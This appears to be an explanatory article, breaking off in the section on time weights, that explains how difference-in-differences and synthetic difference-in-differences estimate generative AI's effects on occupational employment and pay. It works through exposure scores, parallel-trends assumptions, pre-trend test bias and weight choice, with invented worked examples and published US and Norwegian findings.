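# Synthetic difference-in-differences and the effects of generative AI on occupations

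## What does it mean to measure the effect of ChatGPT on an occupation?

Synthetic difference-in-differences is a statistical method for estimating how an event affected people, places or firms when nobody ran an experiment. It dates from 2021 and combines two older techniques, difference-in-differences and synthetic control. Economists now apply it to generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images on request), especially ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. They usually study occupations, such as bookkeeping, nursing and software development, and ask whether the release changed employment, unemployment or pay in them.

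Comparing the figures before and after that date cannot isolate ChatGPT's effect, because other things changed too. Norway's central bank, for example, raised its policy rate from zero in September 2021 to 4.5 percent by January 2024 (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026, *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*). A fall in hiring over those years could come from higher interest rates, ChatGPT or both.

### The missing counterfactual

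An effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Let $Y_{it}(1)$ be the average weekly earnings of occupation $i$ in month $t$ in a world with ChatGPT, and $Y_{it}(0)$ its earnings in the same month in a world without it. The effect is $Y_{it}(1) - Y_{it}(0)$. From December 2022 onwards, the statistics contain only $Y_{it}(1)$, and collecting more data cannot supply $Y_{it}(0)$. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The State of Applied Econometrics*, call this by its standard name, the "fundamental problem of causal inference". Researchers get around it by comparing units that received different treatments.

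Economists can measure the effect of a minimum wage increase by comparing states that raise theirs with states that do not. ChatGPT offers no such comparison group without access, since accountants and roofers got it on the same day. But occupations differ in how much a text-producing program can do for their work, so economists compare those where the release could matter a great deal with those where it could matter little. For example, they use roofers to estimate what would have happened to accountants without ChatGPT. This requires a way to sort occupations and a reason to trust the comparison.

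### Scoring exposure

Researchers sort occupations by exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) could do, or how much of it people already use one for. The main scores draw on O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks and abilities involved in roughly a thousand occupations.

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) had human raters and, separately, GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. A task was labelled E1 if the model alone would suffice, E2 if someone would first have to build extra software around the model, and E0 if neither would help enough. Most later studies use the score $\beta$, which is the share of an occupation's tasks labelled E1 plus half the share labelled E2. An occupation with ten equally important tasks,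 two of them E1 and four E2, scores $0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.4$. When Hernæs and Kostøl applied the scores to Norwegian occupations, office cleaners scored 0.028 and one group of software developers scored 0.765. The raters had in mind the models of early 2023, so the scores don't reflect the technology's considerable progress since then.

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, scored occupations by the abilities they require instead of the tasks they involve. They took crowd-sourced ratings of how closely language modelling relates to each of 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension or arm-hand steadiness, and averaged them for each occupation, giving more weight to the abilities it uses most. Telemarketers had the highest score. Felten and colleagues called the score "exposure" because the word leaves open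 whether the technology helps workers or replaces them.

That openness is awkward for anyone trying to predict job losses, and Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, tried to narrow it. For each occupation they built a complementarity score $\theta_i$ between 0 and 1, which is higher where errors are costly, where the work happens face to face, or where training takes years. They then marked down an earlier, general-AI version of the Felten index:

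$$\text{adjusted exposure}_i = \text{exposure}_i \times \big(1 - (\theta_i - \theta_{\min})\big)$$

The lowest $\theta$ is 0.31, for hand cutters and trimmers, and the median is 0.58, so an occupation with the median $\theta$ keeps 73 percent of its original score. Lawyers and telemarketers have similar raw exposure, but telemarketers have very little complementarity, so the adjustment lowers their score less than it lowers lawyers'. Pizzinelli and colleagues used their own judgement to choose the components of $\theta$, and they expect the adjustment to matter less if people come to trust AI with more responsibility.

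A third approach uses records of use instead of judgement. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) matched a million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to O\*NET tasks. They counted a task as showing use if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. About 36 percent of occupations showed use in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only about 4 percent did in at least three quarters. These counts still do not measure adoption within an occupation, because someone who asks Claude for a diet plan adds to the count for dietitians whether or not any dietitian uses Claude.

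The scores disagree about some occupations. They are also all continuous, while the simplest methods need two groups. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) use a typical solution in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*. They compute the share of each occupation's tasks that appear in the Claude data and split the occupations at the median. Those above the median are the treated group, and the rest are the controls.

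### The average effect on the treated, and a two-by-two table

With the groups fixed, it is possible to say exactly what these studies try to estimate. The average effect on the treated is the mean of $Y_{it}(1) - Y_{it}(0)$ over treated occupations after the start date:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y_{it}(1) - Y_{it}(0) \mid i \text{ treated},\ t \text{ after release}\,\big]$$

The effect is an average over exposed occupations, such as accountants and software developers. It doesn't measure how ChatGPT would affect roofers if their work were exposed to it. What the average measures also depends on the weights. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025) explain in *Difference-in-Differences Designs* that weighting counties of unequal size by population changes the question being asked. Here, an unweighted mean describes the typical exposed occupation, and a mean weighted by employment describes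 the typical exposed worker.

Difference-in-differences (DiD) estimates $\tau$ from four averages. The figures below are invented.

| Mean weekly earnings | Before release | After release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated occupations | $1,200 | $1,260 | +$60 |
| Control occupations | $800 | $848 | +$48 |
| Gap | $400 | $412 | **+$12** |

The $60 rise among treated occupations combines the effect of ChatGPT with inflation and everything else that moved pay in those years. The $412 gap after the release exists mostly because accountants already earned more than roofers. DiD subtracts the control group's $48 rise from the treated group's $60 rise, which leaves $12. The researcher assumes that without ChatGPT, treated pay would also have risen by $48, to $1,248, and compares this counterfactual with the recorded $1,260.

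Hernæs and Kostøl found that between October 2022 and February 2026, private-sector employment in Norway grew by 0.1 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.3 percent in the least exposed fifth, a difference of −0.2 percentage points.

### Parallel trends

The step from $48 to $1,248 is an assumption, and the whole method stands on it. In a comparison of one period before the treatment with one period after, as set out by Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, it reads:

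$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y_{i,2}(0) - Y_{i,1}(0) \mid \text{treated}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[Y_{i,2}(0) - Y_{i,1}(0) \mid \text{control}\big]$$

One assumption is that, without the treatment, both groups' averages would have changed by the same amount. The averages themselves can differ by any amount. Lawyers can earn three times what cleaners earn, provided that nothing apart from ChatGPT would have changed the gap. A second assumption, called no anticipation, is that the release had no effect before it happened. The sudden release makes this more plausible, although Chen and colleagues concede that some firms and workers had tried such tools earlier.

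Whether parallel trends holds depends on the units of measurement. In the table, the treated group gained $12 relative to the controls. But treated pay rose by 5 percent and control pay by 6, so in percentages the same data give an effect of −1 percentage point. Athey and Imbens warn that the two versions can differ even in sign when the groups start from different levels. Eloundou and colleagues and Felten and colleagues both found that exposure rises with wages, so exposed occupations do tend to start from higher pay. If pay in the two groups would have grown in parallel in dollars, it generally would not have done so in percentages, and there is rarely a reason in economic theory to expect one rather than the other.

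### The regression

In practice researchers have hundreds of occupations and many months of data, and they let a regression do the subtraction. The usual form is the two-way fixed-effects regression:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta W_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is a constant for each occupation, which removes lasting differences in level between occupations, and $\delta_t$ is a constant for each month, which removes changes common to all occupations. $W_{it}$ equals 1 for treated occupations from the start date onwards and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the remaining noise. The coefficient $\beta$ (unrelated to the exposure score of the same name) is the estimated effect. With two groups and two periods, least squares gives the same figure as the table, $12.

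Econometricians have recently grown wary of this regression because, when units start treatment at different times and effects vary, it can use already-treated units as controls for newly treated ones. In bad cases, the estimate has the opposite sign to every true effect. Studies of ChatGPT mostly avoid this problem because they give all treated occupations the same start date. That date marks when the tool became available, but people adopted it gradually and unevenly. Chen and colleagues therefore interpret their estimate as the average response to the tool becoming available. If only some of the workers in an exposed occupation ever used a language model, the effect on those workers could be considerably larger than $\beta$.

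### The event study

Nobody can check parallel trends after the release, since that would take the missing counterfactual. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together beforehand. For this they replace the single $\beta$ with one coefficient per month:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \sum_{k \neq -1} \beta_k \cdot \mathbf{1}\{t - T_0 = k\} \cdot D_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$T_0$ is the start date, $D_i$ equals 1 for treated occupations, and $k$ counts months from the start. The researcher leaves out month −1 as the base, so each $\beta_k$ is a DiD between month $k$ and the last month before treatment. A plot of these coefficients is an event study. If the groups had been moving in parallel, the points before the start date should scatter around zero, and an effect should move the later points away from zero. Chen and colleagues saw the unemployment gap drifting well before 2022,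 so they turned to synthetic difference-in-differences.

A flat line before the start date helps, but it doesn't rule out other causes of a later change. Roth and colleagues repeat an example from Kahn-Lang and Lang. The average heights of boys and girls grow in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge, and a researcher who looked only at the parallel period might attribute the divergence to bar mitzvahs. Something other than ChatGPT, most obviously rising interest rates, could likewise have caused office work and manual work to diverge at the end of 2022.

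Noise can also hide a trend that began before ChatGPT. Suppose ChatGPT had no effect on pay, but pay in the two groups was drifting apart at a steady rate before and after its release. The coefficient one period before the base period would then be as large, in absolute value, as the coefficient one period after it. If the two are equally noisy, a test that detects the drift beforehand only half the time will also find a false effect afterward half the time, ten times the 5 percent error rate researchers think they have accepted.

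### Synthetic control

A researcher can weight the controls to build a better comparison than their plain average, which may not move in parallel with the treated group. Abadie and Gardeazabal (2003), in *The Economic Costs of Conflict*, used this method to study the Basque Country, where terrorism broke out in the late 1960s. No other Spanish region resembled it closely enough, so they constructed a weighted average of several regions that matched the Basque economy before the violence. *Basic Synthetic Control*, an online tutorial that reproduces the study, gives weights of 85 percent to Catalonia and 15 percent to Madrid. After the outbreak, Basque output per head fell by about 10 percentage points relative to this synthetic region. In general, the researcher chooses nonnegative weights $\omega_j$ that sum to one and bring $\sum_j \omega_j Y_{jt}$ as close as possible to the treated unit's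 outcome in every period before treatment. This is stricter than requiring parallel trends, because the weighted average has to match the outcome's level as well as its movements. For occupations, it would mean finding a weighted average of less exposed jobs with the same pay or unemployment as the exposed ones in every month before ChatGPT's release.

### Every estimate is relative

All these methods treat the controls as untouched. Roth and colleagues note that the standard set-up rules out spillovers and economy-wide effects from the start, because it takes each unit's outcome to depend on its own treatment alone. For a technology that reached everyone at once, this is hard to believe. If the release changed outcomes by $\tau_T$ in treated occupations and by $\tau_C$ in control occupations, then DiD with otherwise parallel trends recovers

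$$\tau_T - \tau_C$$

If AI lowers employment by 3 percent in both the exposed and the control occupations, the estimate is zero. If it lowers employment by 5 percent in the exposed occupations and 2 percent in the control occupations, the estimate is −3 percentage points, which leaves out two fifths of the loss in the exposed occupations and all of the loss in the control occupations.

DiD can also overstate job losses. Suppose exposed occupations (the treated group) and less exposed occupations (the control group) each employ 100,000 workers, and 1,000 people lose jobs in the first group and find jobs in the second. Employment falls by 1 percent in the treated group and rises by 1 percent in the control group. DiD estimates an effect of −2 percentage points, twice the actual fall in the treated group, although total employment has not changed.

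Control occupations usually have some exposure to AI. Eloundou and colleagues estimate that around 80 percent of American workers are in occupations where language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks. In Norway, the least exposed fifth includes electricians, with a score of 0.128, and health care assistants, with 0.113. A split at the median puts occupations with higher scores than these in the control group. The Norwegian figure of −0.2 points is therefore compatible with AI having eliminated or created many jobs in the country, as long as it did so at nearly the same rate in both groups.

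## Why do exposed and unexposed occupations fail to move in parallel?

In the United States, exposed and less exposed occupations were moving differently before ChatGPT's release. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) found that unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022. They drew on unemployment-insurance records, 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles and three million university syllabi, and concluded that ChatGPT's release is a faulty natural experiment for studying AI's effect on jobs.

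### Unemployment risk by occupation

American states report each month how many people are claiming unemployment benefits and which of 22 broad occupation groups they last worked in. Frank and colleagues compare these claims with employment. If a group in a given state and month has $u$ claimants in the reference week and $e$ people in work, then

$$\text{unemployment risk} = \frac{4u}{4u + e}$$

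Multiplying by 4 roughly converts a week of claims into a month. A group with 1,000 claimants and 100,000 people in work has a risk of 4,000/104,000, or 3.8 percent. Many people claim for several weeks in a row, so this probably overstates the level of risk, but it hardly affects comparisons between groups or over time. Each group's exposure is the average Eloundou score of its occupations, and ranges from 0.07 for construction to 0.74 for computing and mathematics.

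The records cover January 2015 to October 2025. Exposed workers were at lower risk for most of that period. Frank and colleagues estimate that risk was typically 20 to 80 percent lower in a fully exposed group than in an unexposed one. The gap widened in 2020 and 2021, narrowed sharply from early 2022, and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. The table gives average risk, in percent, for five of the groups.

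| Occupation group | Exposure | 2015–19 | 2020–21 | 2022 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 0.74 | 3.8 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Office and administrative support | 0.60 | 3.3 | 9.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Legal | 0.49 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Food preparation and serving | 0.15 | 2.7 | 15.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Construction | 0.07 | 11.8 | 16.9 | 8.4 | 8.8 |

Risk in the most exposed groups was lowest in early 2022 and was already rising when ChatGPT appeared. It levelled off in the quarters after the release. Frank and colleagues found the same pattern with the Felten scores and with scores built from conversations with Claude.

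Frank and colleagues doubt that an earlier AI tool, GitHub's Copilot, fully explains the early start. Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types, became publicly available in June 2022. It could have affected programmers, they argue, but probably not office administrators, engineers or lawyers, whose unemployment risk rose at about the same time. The researchers also doubt that employers cut back in anticipation of better AI, because risk should then have kept rising as the tools spread.

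Job postings in exposed and unexposed occupations also diverged early. Audoly, Guerin and Topa (2026), in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?*, used a different exposure score to compare postings in highly exposed occupations with postings in the rest, quarter by quarter. The relative decline in highly exposed occupations began before 2022, showed no clear further break after ChatGPT's release, and stopped growing after 2023.

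### New graduates

Insurance claims miss most new graduates, who often haven't worked long enough to qualify for benefits, so Frank and colleagues used LinkedIn profiles to study them. They compared each graduating class's share of first jobs in exposed occupations with its share of all first jobs. If the class of 2022 filled 10 percent of all first jobs that started in a given month but only 9 percent of those in the most exposed tenth of occupations, its gap would be −10 percent. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse on this measure than the classes of 2013 to 2020, both before and after the release. They also fell short in well-paid jobs generally, which suggests a poor market for graduates more than a problem specific to exposed work.

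When Frank and colleagues counted only first jobs that began within 12 months of graduation, the class of 2023 found jobs in exposed occupations faster than other jobs, as earlier classes had. Without that limit, graduates in the classes of 2023 and 2024 who entered exposed occupations seemed to have searched about half a month longer than their classmates, which would suggest an AI effect. But that comparison omits the slowest searches in recent classes because the job records stop in December 2024.

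Frank and colleagues used the syllabi to measure how much graduates had studied work that language models can do. They compared each course's stated learning objectives with O\*NET tasks, gave more weight to exposed tasks, and averaged the results by university and subject. After the release, graduates with more exposed coursework had slightly shorter job searches (0.024 standard deviations for each standard deviation of coursework exposure). This is hard to reconcile with a collapse in the value of those skills, although students choose their own subjects and the syllabi date from 2017 or earlier. In the same regressions, however, the association between pay and the exposure of a graduate's first job weakened by about 70 percent. One standard deviation more exposure went with 0.089 standard deviations more pay before the release and 0.027 afterwards.

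### What counts against this reading

The table poses a problem for Frank and colleagues' argument. Between 2022 and 2023–25, risk rose in 20 of the 22 groups, by 87 percent in computing but only 5 percent in construction. They correctly point out that averages over long windows cannot date a rise that began during 2022. But risk in computing also ended up 19 percent above its 2015–19 level, while risk in construction ended up 25 percent below. A return to normal after an unusually good year would not produce this pattern.

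Frank and colleagues also searched for breaks in the monthly series. They found one in April 2022 in every fifth of the exposure range, including the least exposed, and another between April and June 2023 in only the three most exposed fifths. They interpret the 2023 break as risk flattening or falling, but the procedure can't by itself distinguish a rise that is levelling off from one that is continuing, because it fits a constant level between breaks and so detects jumps in the average.

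The records are also incomplete, as California reported no computing claimants in 48 of the 70 months from January 2020 to October 2025. The early-2022 turn still appears when Frank and colleagues drop California, but dropping it removes a large part of the technology industry. In Alaska, California and Washington, computing risk did rise after the release, and they accept that timing alone cannot rule out that AI contributed there.

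The most serious contrary evidence concerns young workers. Dominski and Lee, in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025, since revised), followed occupations from early 2023 to the first half of 2026. Employment of workers under 30 fell more in occupations where AI exposure had risen more, but they found no such relation among workers aged 30 to 64. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, whose payroll research Frank and colleagues discuss at length, estimate that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations is about 19 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. This is mainly because firms hired fewer of them, which would barely show up in insurance claims.

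The decline in exposed occupations began before ChatGPT's release, so something else was hurting their workers in 2022. This doesn't rule out a later effect of AI, especially since the models improved gradually and the insurance records end in October 2025. But it is a problem for difference-in-differences, because a researcher who uses November 2022 as the start date has to explain why exposed occupations would have stopped falling behind unexposed ones then without AI.

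### Forces that hit exposed occupations differently

The pandemic affected exposed and unexposed occupations differently before generative AI could. Average unemployment risk in 2020–21 was nearly six times its pre-pandemic level in food service, where few people could work from home, but only 1.7 times in computing. A comparison that begins in 2020 therefore starts when the gap between the two groups was badly distorted.

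Remote work persisted after the pandemic, and it may have made inexperienced staff less attractive to employers because they are harder to train and supervise at a distance. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Occupations more exposed to generative AI also tend to be better suited to remote work, with a rank correlation of 0.77. In separate regressions, a score two standard deviations higher on either measure was associated with a junior share of new hires about 5 percentage points lower by 2025. When both scores were in the same regression, the remote-work estimate held up, but the AI estimate shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

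Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, use what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation to attribute 64 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since 2017–19 to remote work. In jobs that people can do remotely, young graduates' unemployment rate rose by almost a percentage point, while the rate for older workers fell slightly. They also found from one large company's records that it hired fewer inexperienced workers while its offices were closed and, after reopening, still preferred experienced people for teams spread across sites.

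Timing is also a problem for the remote-work explanation. In Lambert and Schindler's own data, the junior share of hires dipped in 2020–21, but its long decline began only in late 2022, just as ChatGPT arrived. If remote work caused that decline, employers took more than two years to react after offices emptied.

The technology industry went through its own boom and bust. Postings for software developers peaked in late February 2022 at more than double their level of two years earlier, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog post *Was there a tech-hiring bubble?* From April to December 2022, layoffs rose by 65.5 percent in the information industry and by 26 percent overall. By July 2025, technology postings were 36 percent below their February 2020 level. Indeed Hiring Lab's *The US Tech Hiring Freeze Continues* (2025) reports that nearly half of the net fall from the peak came before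 ChatGPT's release. Since late 2023, technology postings have moved roughly in line with postings for less exposed jobs such as nursing and construction. They have also held up better in cities where other hiring was strong. In Austin they fell 28 percent while other postings rose 11 percent, and in Boston they fell 51 percent while other postings fell 8 percent. This pattern points to the ordinary business cycle, but Indeed leaves open the possibility that postings would have recovered by now without AI.

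A change in tax law may have added to the bust. From 2022, American firms had to spread the deduction for software developers' salaries over five years instead of taking it at once. Frank and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, since they know of no peer-reviewed estimate of the change's effect on employment.

Interest rates began rising in March 2022, at almost the same time as unemployment risk in exposed occupations. Frank and colleagues let the effect of exposure vary with the US policy rate and found that a fully exposed group had 66 percent lower risk than an unexposed one when the rate was zero, but only 19 percent lower when it was 5 percent. It isn't obvious that higher rates should hurt office workers more than builders, whose industry also depends on borrowing. A regression that ignored the link with interest rates produced an estimate of an 82 percent relative rise in risk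 for a fully exposed group after ChatGPT's release. When the researchers allowed for that link, the estimate became negative and was no longer statistically significant.

This is a strong reason to question the start date, but weak evidence that interest rates were the cause. The policy rate exceeded 3 percent in only two months before ChatGPT's release, so the effect the regression attributes to interest rates could be due to AI.

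Long-run growth in professional work can bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Indeed Hiring Lab reports, using official survey data, that employment in computing and mathematics grew by 19 percent between 2019 and 2024, compared with 2.4 percent for the whole economy. Some of that growth came from the boom. But if exposed occupations would otherwise have kept growing faster than others, equal growth after 2022 would hide a loss, and DiD would show no effect.

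### The bias as a formula

All of these forces fit one model. Let the outcome of occupation $i$ in month $t$ without ChatGPT be

$$Y_{it}(0) = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \lambda_i F_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

As before, $\alpha_i$ is the occupation's lasting level, $\delta_t$ is whatever moves all occupations equally, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is noise that averages to zero. The new term multiplies $F_t$, the size of a common shock in month $t$, such as the policy rate, by $\lambda_i$, the loading, which is how strongly occupation $i$ responds to that shock. Economists call this a latent factor model because they usually observe neither the shock nor the loadings.

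Write $\bar\lambda_T$ and $\bar\lambda_C$ for the average loadings of treated and control occupations, and $\bar F_{\text{pre}}$ and $\bar F_{\text{post}}$ for the average shock before and after the start date. The expected change in each group is

$$\text{treated: } (\bar\delta_{\text{post}} - \bar\delta_{\text{pre}}) + \bar\lambda_T(\bar F_{\text{post}} - \bar F_{\text{pre}}) + \tau$$

$$\text{control: } (\bar\delta_{\text{post}} - \bar\delta_{\text{pre}}) + \bar\lambda_C(\bar F_{\text{post}} - \bar F_{\text{pre}})$$

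The occupation levels have dropped out because each group is compared with itself, and $\tau$ is the average effect on the treated. Subtracting the second line from the first removes the part common to all occupations and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{DiD}] = \tau + \underbrace{(\bar\lambda_T - \bar\lambda_C)(\bar F_{\text{post}} - \bar F_{\text{pre}})}_{\text{bias}}$$

The bias is the difference between the two groups' average loadings times the change in the average shock. It is zero if the two groups respond equally to the shock, or if the average shock was the same before and after the start date. A control group built to have the same average loading as the treated group would remove the bias however the shock changed.

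The interest-rate regression gives a rough idea of how large the bias could be. Each additional percentage point on the policy rate is associated with a 0.075 increase in the base-10 logarithm of unemployment risk in a fully exposed group relative to an unexposed one. Computing and construction differ in exposure by 0.67, so their loadings differ by about 0.05. If the average rate is 3 points higher after the start date than before, the bias is 0.15, and unemployment risk in computing would appear to rise by about 42 percent relative to construction even if AI had no effect. This calculation treats the association as causal, which Frank and colleagues decline to do.

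A steady trend is the special case $F_t = t$. With 24 months on each side of the start date, the average month after it is 24 months later than the average month before, so the bias is 24 times the difference in monthly growth. Lengthening both windows increases the bias. When several shocks occur at once, their biases add up, and some may cancel. Fast growth in professional work can offset the end of a hiring boom in one period but not in the next.

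### Why passing a pre-trend test is weak protection

Researchers usually defend parallel trends by showing an event study with no significant differences before the start date. In the factor model, the expected coefficient for an earlier month $k$ is

$$\beta_k = (\bar\lambda_T - \bar\lambda_C)(F_k - F_{-1})$$

where month −1 is the base. If the shock was flat beforehand, every one of these coefficients is zero however much the loadings differ. A study that observed only 2021, when American interest rates sat near zero, could not have discovered that exposed occupations respond differently to high ones.

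The test may miss a shock even if it moved in the earlier periods. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) simulated two groups that drifted apart by 0.05 standard deviations per period. With 1,000 units, a joint test of the earlier coefficients detected the drift 63 percent of the time. The test had less power with fewer units, and studies of occupations often have only a few hundred.

Relying on the test for pre-trends can also make estimates worse. Researchers tend to drop designs that fail the test and report those that pass. When the groups really are drifting apart, a design passes mostly because noise hid the drift, and the same noise can distort the estimated effect. The econometrician Jonathan Roth made this argument in *Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?* (2018) and published a more developed version in 2022.

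A small case shows how. Suppose ChatGPT had no effect and the gap between the groups grows by $d$ each period. Let $e_t$ be the noise in the gap, independent across periods, normally distributed and equally large in each. Measured from base period −1, the estimates for the period before it and the period after it are

$$\hat\beta_{-2} = -d + e_{-2} - e_{-1}, \qquad \hat\beta_0 = d + e_0 - e_{-1}$$

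Both contain $e_{-1}$, because both use the same base. If the earlier estimate comes out at exactly zero, the noise must have offset the drift, so that $e_{-2} - e_{-1} = d$. On average half of this comes from each period, which makes the expected value of $e_{-1}$ equal to $-d/2$. The expected value of the later estimate is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_0 \mid \hat\beta_{-2} = 0] = d + \tfrac{d}{2} = 1.5\,d$$

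A researcher who saw a perfectly flat line before treatment would report a false effect 50 percent larger than the drift alone would produce. Roth shows that the bias grows in this way for any trend that moves steadily in one direction, given reasonable conditions on how the errors are correlated. If the trends are parallel, selecting designs that pass the pre-trend test leaves the estimate unbiased. In the simulations in *Beyond the Illusion of Power*, which had no true effect, the false-positive rate among designs that passed rose to 20 percent, compared with the 5 percent researchers expect. At larger drifts, no design passed.

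*Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) derives confidence intervals that remain valid after a design has passed a test for parallel trends before treatment. The intervals widen with the size of the earlier departures from parallel trends. The researcher must set an acceptable level of departure in advance and assume that, if the earlier departures stay below it, the later ones are no larger than the earlier ones. This is a strong assumption for ChatGPT, because American interest rates were above 3 percent for far longer after its release than before it.

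## How does synthetic difference-in-differences choose its weights and compute an effect?

When exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT's release, a researcher can drop some controls, or start the data later, until the two groups' trends look parallel. Doing this by hand brings back the selection problem that Roth described, because readers can't tell how many versions the researcher tried. *Synthetic Difference-in-Differences* (Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues, 2021) replaced this search with a fixed procedure that picks the comparison from the data.

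Synthetic difference-in-differences (SDID) has four steps. The researcher computes a penalty from the month-to-month changes in the control occupations, uses it to choose weights on those occupations, chooses a second set of weights on the periods before treatment, and then runs the usual two-way fixed-effects regression with both sets of weights. According to Clarke, Pailañir and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Difference-in-Differences Estimation*, the data must include an outcome for every occupation in every period and at least two periods before treatment, and no occupation can be treated from the beginning.

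In the latent factor model, the bias of DiD comes from the difference in average loadings between the two groups. The loadings are unobserved, but they affect past outcomes. For example, an occupation that responds strongly to interest rates will have moved more than others whenever rates changed. If a weighted average of controls ran parallel to the treated occupations while the shock varied, it probably has about the same loading as they do. SDID therefore matches past paths, without estimating the shocks or loadings as *interactive fixed effects* methods do. *Small Samples and Short Panels* (2026) suggests that SDID may perform better than those methods when there are too few units or periods to meet their assumptions.

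### Four invented occupations

The table shows employment, in thousands, in one treated occupation and three controls. ChatGPT arrives between periods 3 and 4.

| | Loading | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 2 | 30 | 32 | 34 | 37 |
| Control A | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Control B | 1 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 19 |
| Control C | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 17 |
| *Common shock* | | *0* | *1* | *2* | *4* |

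Each occupation's employment is its starting level plus its loading times the shock, with no noise. Without ChatGPT, employment in the treated occupation would have been $30 + 2 \times 4 = 38$ thousand in period 4. It is 37 thousand, so the true effect is −1 thousand. The researcher sees the employment figures but not the loadings or the shock.

The DiD estimate has the wrong sign. Treated employment averages 32 before the release and 37 after it, a rise of 5. The controls rise by 0, 3 and 9, or 4 on average, so the estimate is +1. The controls have an average loading of 4/3, compared with a treated loading of 2, and the shock in period 4 is 3 above its earlier average, so the bias is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 3 = 2$.

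Synthetic control does much worse. The treated occupation is larger than every control, and A is the largest control in each earlier period, so moving any weight away from A worsens the match in levels. The method therefore puts all its weight on A, which does not respond to the shock, and gives an estimate of $37 - 20 = +17$. A careful researcher would not report this figure, because A was already 10 to 14 thousand below the treated occupation before the release.

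### The unit weights

SDID chooses the weights on control occupations by solving

$$(\hat\omega_0, \hat\omega) = \arg\min_{\omega_0,\,\omega}\; \sum_{t=1}^{T_{\text{pre}}} \Big(\omega_0 + \sum_{i \in \text{controls}} \omega_i Y_{it} - \bar Y_{\text{tr},t}\Big)^2 + \zeta^2\, T_{\text{pre}} \sum_{i \in \text{controls}} \omega_i^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \omega_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i \in \text{controls}} \omega_i = 1$$

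Here $\bar Y_{\text{tr},t}$ is the unweighted average of the treated occupations in period $t$, and $T_{\text{pre}}$ is the number of periods before treatment. The first sum is small when the weighted controls run parallel to the treated average. The last term is a ridge penalty that grows as the weights become more uneven, and $\zeta$ sets its strength.

The intercept $\omega_0$ absorbs any constant difference in level, so the weights only have to reproduce the treated group's changes over time. In the example, treated employment grew by 2 thousand per period before the release, while A grew by 0, B by 1 and C by 3. Any weights that give average growth of 2 thousand make the paths parallel. Half on B and half on C gives this average, and so does one third on A and two thirds on C.

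Without a penalty, the researcher would have no reason to prefer any of these answers over the others. A vanishingly small penalty selects the parallel weights with the smallest sum of squares, which are 1/7 on A, 2/7 on B and 4/7 on C. The weighted average of the controls is then 10, 12 and 14 in the earlier periods, always 20 below the treated occupation, and 18 in period 4.

Quispe and Grijalba (2024), in *Impact of the Availability of Chat-GPT on Software Development Activity*, call these weights "factor loadings", which is confusing because a loading usually means how strongly a unit responds to a shock. Control C has a loading of 3 but a weight of 4/7, its share in a mixture whose overall response to the shock matches that of the treated occupation.

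Because the weights must sum to one, changes common to all occupations cancel out of the estimated effect. If the weights summed to 0.9, a tenth of every economy-wide rise in employment would remain in the estimate. For the same reason, adding the same number to every occupation's employment in a given month does not change the weights.

Because the weights cannot be negative, the synthetic occupation is always a weighted average of control occupations. This prevents extrapolation, but it also means that some treated occupations cannot be matched. Suppose the treated occupation had a loading of 4. No average of 0, 1 and 3 reaches 4, so the closest match is C alone, and the gap between it and the treated occupation would widen in every period. The treated group's level can lie outside the range of the controls' levels, because the intercept absorbs the difference, but its *movements* must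 lie within the range of the controls' movements. Clarke and colleagues count it as an advantage of SDID over synthetic control that the treated unit need not lie within the range of the controls (their "convex hull"), but this is true only for levels. If software developers gained more from the hiring boom of 2021 than any less exposed occupation did, no set of unit weights can reproduce their path.

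### The time weights

DiD compares the later periods with a plain average of all the earlier ones, including any that were highly unusual, such as the spring of 2020. SDID chooses the baseline by solving nearly the same problem with occupations and periods exchanged:

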